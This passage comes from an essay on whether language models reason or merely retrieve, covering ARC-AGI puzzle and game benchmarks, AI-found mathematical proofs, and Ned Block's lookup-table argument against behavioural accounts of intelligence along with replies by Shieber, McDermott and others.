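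Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, reject this interpretation. They argue that asking a model to think step by step only prompts it to imitate how people set out their reasoning, a style that accompanies correct answers in the training text. In their view, models generate plausible explanations, the first half of inference, but never test them without help from another system. They think the need for this help proves their point.

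That argument is strongest when a model writes its answer immediately. An ARC puzzle puts the evidence in the context, so a model can write down a rule, test it on the second pair, and try another if it fails. The traces contain many such reversals, including one in which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that its solution broke a requirement and then re-examined the arrangement of boxes. A written trace may not describe what the network actually did, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of adding 36 and 59 showed. But Haiku wrote its account after it had the answer, whereas a reasoning model writes before answering, and each step becomes input to the next. A model that imitates a procedure for enough steps and discards the failures can therefore achieve what the procedure would.

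The Foundation describes a different limit. It says that reasoning models succeed where the underlying model already knows the field well and the answers can be checked exactly, and that human reasoning does not depend on knowledge in this way. The claim about humans is doubtful. Chess masters and doctors reason much better in their own fields than outside them, and the students who were asked about pharaohs reasoned sensibly from a mistaken idea of how long kings reign.

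### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 makes stored answers even less useful. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or select a cell, but nobody explains the goal or what the keys do. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with how many people need, so acting at random scores almost nothing.

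The designers also had to decide whether two games were too alike, so they compared the shortest programs they could use to solve them. If one program could solve both games and was less than half the combined length of two separate programs, the games probably shared too much. This test compares how the games are solved, which matters more here than how many cells match.

In the spring of 2026, the leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's staff reviewed 160 replays for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and found that the models often understood what one action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. The test setup was part of the problem. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the games, although it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous open problem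 in mathematics. Its score tripled when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long sessions.

In September, the same change raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand it had invented to track the state and plan its moves.

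Memory matters a great deal here, but it differs from the memory in exemplar theories. The model recalls what it found out a few minutes earlier in the same game and uses those findings as premises for its next step. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest system that uses this kind of memory and reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Its agents test a guess about the rules with a short burst of actions, then record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. The system does not train its weights on the test games. Alexis Fox and colleagues, who won the prize for the best paper of 2026, gave a model the complete history of what it had seen and done and let it search that history with code.

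Recall of similar games explains these results poorly, because the test games were secret and unlike existing ones. Companies could still have trained on large numbers of invented games by the autumn, as they may have done with the puzzles. Knowing the public games is not enough to do well on the test games, at least for smaller systems. A prize-winner in the contest's first stage told ARC Prize that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results.

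### Proofs that nobody had written

The designer of an ARC puzzle already knows its answer, but in the autumn of 2026 AI systems solved problems whose answers nobody knew. In October, OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The models found the proof on October 18, and by the next day it had been written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

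The second result concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. Trying every choice takes $2^n$ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that, for some fixed $\delta > 0$, every algorithm needs at least $2^{\delta n}$ steps in the worst case. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it in October with algorithms that take $2^{o(n)}$ steps, which is fewer than $2^{\delta n}$ for any $\delta > 0$ once $n$ is large enough. Anthropic states in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

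Hard retrieval can't explain either result, because there was no proof or algorithm to retrieve. The 3-SAT result is especially strong evidence against it, because researchers had built many other results on the hypothesis that no such algorithm exists. A system that returned whatever its training text made most likely would have repeated that hypothesis.

Soft retrieval is harder to rule out. Training on most of published mathematics exposes a model to thousands of techniques, and a new proof might combine several of them in a new way. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that simpler proofs of the 3-SAT result appeared within days, which suggests that the main idea was within reach of known methods. But human proofs also combine known techniques, and every step in a Lean proof applies an existing rule of inference. If recombining familiar pieces counts as retrieval, then so does nearly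 all of mathematics, and the term no longer distinguishes between explanations. The difficult part is finding which of an astronomical number of combinations works, and a similarity formula doesn't do that.

The laboratories' accounts show when the systems found the results and, for Claude's algorithm, that nobody helped, but not what happened inside the networks. The systems may have reasoned at length and discarded many failed attempts, which would fit what raised the ARC scores. Mathematics also meets both of the Foundation's conditions, since the literature is enormous and a proof can be checked exactly. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team made this connection itself, saying that AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them, and citing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. The team's next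 benchmark, planned for early 2027, will test whether systems can come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones.

In a stricter experiment, researchers would train a model without the papers that a proof draws on, just as the sums were withheld, and see whether it still found the proof. With a leading model, each result would require repeating an entire training run.

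## Ned Block's lookup-table machine

Chollet designed his puzzles so that stored answers would not help. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a store of answers so complete that it always contains a suitable one. He was attacking the idea behind the Turing test. In 1950, Alan Turing had proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. Judges can be gullible, so Block first strengthened the idea by leaving them out. In the stronger version, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people.

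English has a limited number of words and a typist can type only so many in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagines a huge team that lists every one in which the second speaker's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. The judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. Every reply comes from hard retrieval. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster".

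His argument runs as follows:

1. On the behavioural account, anything that has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says is intelligent.
2. A machine could hold a complete table of sensible conversations and reply by looking up the next line.
3. That machine would have the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says.
4. It would have no intelligence.
5. Therefore the behavioural account is false.
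6. If the table recorded exactly what one real person would say, the machine and the person would match in everything they could say, yet only the person would be intelligent. Therefore intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its replies.

Block supports the fourth step with a story about a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by repeating each one's moves against the other. The man seems brilliant but is only passing on their skill, just as the machine passes on the skill of the people who filled its table. Block does not say what kind of processing intelligence requires. He allows that Martians might think very differently from people, and argues only that looking up whole conversations is not a way of thinking.

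One published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects the last step of Block's argument because the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, reveals its lack of intelligence. One obvious gap in that behaviour is that a table completed last year contains no replies that reflect this morning's news. Block had considered this gap and answered that a castaway who has heard no news for 25 years can still be intelligent.

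### Could the machine exist?

Suppose only ten words could sensibly come next at each point in a conversation. There would then be 10¹⁰⁰ possible 100-word conversations, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if the table could store each conversation in a single atom, it would need the atoms of about 10²⁰ such universes.

Less restrictive assumptions give far larger numbers. Block allowed 100 sentences for an hour's conversation, with 10¹⁵ meaningful choices for each. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) counts every string of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. The computer scientist Drew McDermott, in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), let the judge type up to 85 words at a time over 50 turns.

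| Estimate | What it counts | Size of table |
|---|---|---|
| Ten choices per word | 100 words | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* | 100 words | 10⁴⁰⁰ |
| Block | 100 sentences | 10¹⁵⁰⁰ |
| McDermott | 50 turns by the judge | more than 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ |

Block also described a smaller machine, which stores a tree with only one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge supplies half of the 100 words, with ten choices for each, the tree needs about 10⁵⁰ replies, or roughly one for every atom in the Earth. A 200-word conversation, which takes about a minute to speak, raises the number back to 10¹⁰⁰.

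The computer scientist Stuart Shieber used these numbers to defend the Turing test. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), he estimated that the universe can store fewer than 10¹⁸⁴ bits, even with one bit in every smallest physically meaningful volume. He rounded this up to 10²⁰⁰. English carries about five bits of information per word, so a conversation of $n$ words has about $2^{5n}$ likely versions. Setting this equal to 10²⁰⁰ gives an $n$ of about 133, so a complete table could cover less than a minute of conversation. Even if he underestimated the universe's capacity by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the limit would be only about 800 words.

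The machine also has to fetch its replies from storage, and no signal travels faster than light. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculated that this cuts the longest Turing Test the machine could pass to about 27 seconds. With a store one mile in radius that holds a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, the limit would be 5.6 seconds.

A machine could still pass a particular test with a small table if the table happened to contain the judge's questions. Shieber proposes choosing the questions at random. Suppose a judge samples $k$ conversations from all possible ones, and the machine replies sensibly in more than three quarters of them. If it could handle fewer than half of all conversations, the chance of this result would be below $e^{-k/16}$. For 1,000 conversations, that bound is about one in 10²⁷. The judge can therefore conclude that the machine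 could handle a large share of all possible conversations, which no table that fits in the universe could do.

Block had already answered the objection about size. He was refuting a claim about what intelligence is, and a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a claim of that kind. He also speculated that matter might be infinitely divisible, so that the whole table could fit inside a head. Shieber replied that, according to current physics, a region's surface area limits the information it can hold, whatever its matter is made of. But Block's argument does not depend on the speculation. Any law his machine breaks is a law of physics, not of psychology, so a world with different physics could contain both the machine and people who think just as people do in ours.

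Shieber accepts that the machine is logically possible, so he and Block disagree less than they seem to. Although sensible replies don't guarantee intelligence by definition, as Block says, Shieber is right that anyone who meets a good conversationalist in this universe can rule out a complete table. Shieber's criterion requires a system to converse sensibly without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. The criterion therefore depends on what is inside the system, as Block wanted, but Shieber shows that behaviour can reveal it. His calculation rules out only complete tables, and an exemplar model, which can answer a question it has never stored, stays well within his size limit.

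### Why the table seems unintelligent

Block's machine differs from a thinking person in several ways. Changing these one at a time helps show which differences support his verdict and whether the verdict also applies to soft retrieval.

People wrote all the machine's answers in advance, so if it makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of it. McDermott extended this point by imagining actors who prepare replies to everything the judge might say next. If they work one reply ahead, the judge is plainly talking to the actors. The same seems true if they work two or three replies ahead, and McDermott could find no point at which the judge would start talking to a machine instead. But Block added in a note that the same table would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, so its human origin can't be the whole reason it lacks intelligence. Retrieval also doesn't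 always rely on answers that someone else supplied. MBRtalk took its pronunciations from a dictionary that people had written, but the people who practised alphabet arithmetic recalled answers they had worked out themselves.

The machine doesn't learn either, but Block also imagined a version whose programmers keep extending the stored conversations forever, reusing tape the machine has already passed, and he still judged it unintelligent. Conversely, the amnesic patient E.P. could understand a task and carry it out, even though he recognised patterns he had just studied no better than chance. Learning therefore seems neither enough for intelligence nor necessary at every moment. An exemplar model does learn, because it stores a trace of each new case, and some also learn which features to attend to.

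The machine matches exactly, so "My dog died" and "My dog dined" lead to unrelated branches, which causes no trouble in a complete table. A machine that accepted near matches could be much smaller, but these two sentences differ by only one letter and need very different replies. Partial matching therefore helps only if the measure of similarity reflects what matters in a conversation. The more an exemplar model's measure does this, the less the model can be criticized for matching blindly. In many of the psychological models, a theorist chose the features or fitted their weights to people's answers, so some of the intelligence may still come from outside the model. MBRtalk and transformers get their measures of similarity from data.

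The entries in Block's table are independent of one another. Changing the reply to "What is 2 + 3?" does not change the reply to "What is 3 + 2?" The traces in MINERVA 2 are also stored separately, but each can affect the answer to many probes, and together they can produce a prototype that none of them contains. On this point, the verdict on Block's table applies to MINERVA 2's store but not to the whole system, because the structure appears at recall.

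The machine's inability to generalise is the most important of these differences, because it explains the size of the table. A system that can't extend one answer to a similar question needs an entry for every question. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* expresses this as a ratio. For a table with $m$ entries of $b$ bits each, its measure of intelligence is

$$\frac{\log_2 m}{mb}$$

The table of 10,000 sums, with eight bits for each answer, scores 13.3 / 80,000, or about 0.0002. Doubling the number of entries adds only 1 to the top of the fraction but doubles the bottom, so a larger table scores lower. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2024) suggested a practical version of this idea, a Turing test that limits the machine to about as much memory as a person has. The verdict on the lookup table does not apply to soft retrieval near its stored cases, because soft retrieval generalises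 there. It partly applies far from any stored case, as the averaging formula's failure on the most toxic bug showed.

Block thought the machine's processing was too elementary. He said it lacks the "richness" intelligence requires, which might involve applying abstract principles of problem solving and learning, but he admitted that he could not define it. By this standard, a single act of soft retrieval is not much better than the table, because the system compares, weights and averages in the same way for every probe. A chain of retrievals, such as counting from H to K, is a stronger candidate, because the person also has to keep the steps in order.

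McDermott disputes even Block's claim that the table lacks intelligence. He imagines that scientists write a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind. In an hour the program can pass through only a finite number of states, so an automatic procedure could turn it into a table of all its possible replies, without actors or scriptwriters. The table would be an optimised version of the program that uses more memory to save work during the conversation. McDermott argues that if the program had beliefs, nobody can simply dismiss the possibility that the table has them too. He thinks people mistakenly judge the trivial lookup procedure instead of the table as a whole.

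This shows that the verdict needs an argument as well as an intuition. But the conversion preserves only the program's answers, not the steps that led to them, and Block claims that the steps matter. Someone could fill the table of 10,000 sums by running column addition 10,000 times, but reading 95 from the entry for 36 + 59 afterwards would not be adding. McDermott's conclusion follows only if having the right structure somewhere in the table is as good as going through the steps, which is the point in dispute.

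Block went further than most of his supporters would. He suggested that a computer that predicted your replies by simulating every particle in your body would arguably not be thinking either, although it would need no enormous table. He said the same of a computer that worked out your replies from a theory of your psychological processes, but according to Shieber, he later said this second claim went too far.

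### Are language models lookup tables?

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, wrote that GPT-4 could seem like a real version of Block's machine. Its training text probably contained trillions of tokens, including conversations from hundreds of millions of people and a vast number of questions with their answers. Neural networks can also memorise randomly assigned labels for millions of examples, where there is no pattern to learn. A model that only reproduced memorised material would deserve no more credit than a student who had found the answer key online.

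Millière and Buckner proposed treating the view that language models are lookup tables as a null hypothesis, which researchers assume until evidence refutes it. Psychologists who study animals similarly look for a simple explanation, such as a reflex, before they credit an animal with reasoning. Millière and Buckner concluded that language models are more than lookup tables, because the models can blend patterns from their training text into new outputs.

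Language models are too small to be literal versions of Block's lookup table. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each stores 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. By Shieber's method, a complete table of that size would cover conversations of fewer than nine words. Yet Millière and Buckner (2026) report in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that language models now reliably pass short controlled Turing tests. They add that models produce text absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount.

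Memorisation can still distort a test, because examiners use exam papers, well-known puzzles and common openings, many of which appear in the training text. Shieber's statistical guarantee does not cover such tests, because their questions are not a random sample of everything anyone could ask. Researchers therefore rewrite problems or write new ones.

A more careful sceptic accepts that language models are not tables but says they interpolate, succeeding on cases close to their training examples and failing elsewhere. On this view they are soft retrieval systems. Producing new output does not refute this, since MBRtalk, which worked by retrieval, also pronounced words that were not in its dictionary. Results on problems far from the training data, such as ARC puzzles, are more relevant. Millière and Buckner also warn that training a model to predict text does not mean it does nothing else.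 Similarly, a system trained on stored cases need not answer by consulting them.

Some critics think the way language models work disqualifies them from being intelligent, whatever they achieve. In *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher Cameron Yetman (2025) includes Gary Marcus and Emily Bender among these critics, and notes that some writers have argued or assumed that the models are little more than lookup tables with an element of chance. This argument has the same form as Block's, and it depends on describing the process correctly. Yetman argues that at least some of the models' behaviour comes from internal representations, so the lookup-table description is wrong for that behaviour.

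For Yetman, a state inside a system represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, using it supports behaviour that still works when conditions change, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. A street map meets these conditions when a walker steers by it, but not when she uses it to mop up milk. The circles that Nanda and colleagues found in their addition network are a good candidate, because the network uses a number's position on them in every sum that contains the number. By contrast, changing an entry in Block's table alters only one reply. Yetman leaves open whether such representations amount to thoughts or understanding. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) also criticises attempts to explain away the impression that language models have minds.

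Language models might still think even if the careful sceptic is right about how they work. Millière and Buckner point out that empiricist philosophers going back to David Hume have held that flexible copying of abstract patterns from experience could be the basis of intelligence, including creativity and rational choice. Nick Chater's view that people improvise their thoughts from precedents is similar. Pruss, by contrast, finds it obvious that matching a question to a database entry is not thinking, but his example is a machine with a complete table of replies, not one that combines partial matches.

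Block considered what he would say if human beings turned out to work like his machine. He thought the word "intelligence" might refer to whatever process people actually use, in which case he would have to call the machine intelligent. He was confident that people do not work this way, because psychology experiments are strong evidence against the idea that they search a list of stored conversations. Those experiments are much weaker evidence against soft retrieval. If Chater is right about people, then on this reading of "intelligence" some form of soft retrieval is thinking, and Block's argument gives no reason to deny that a machine that works the same way thinks.
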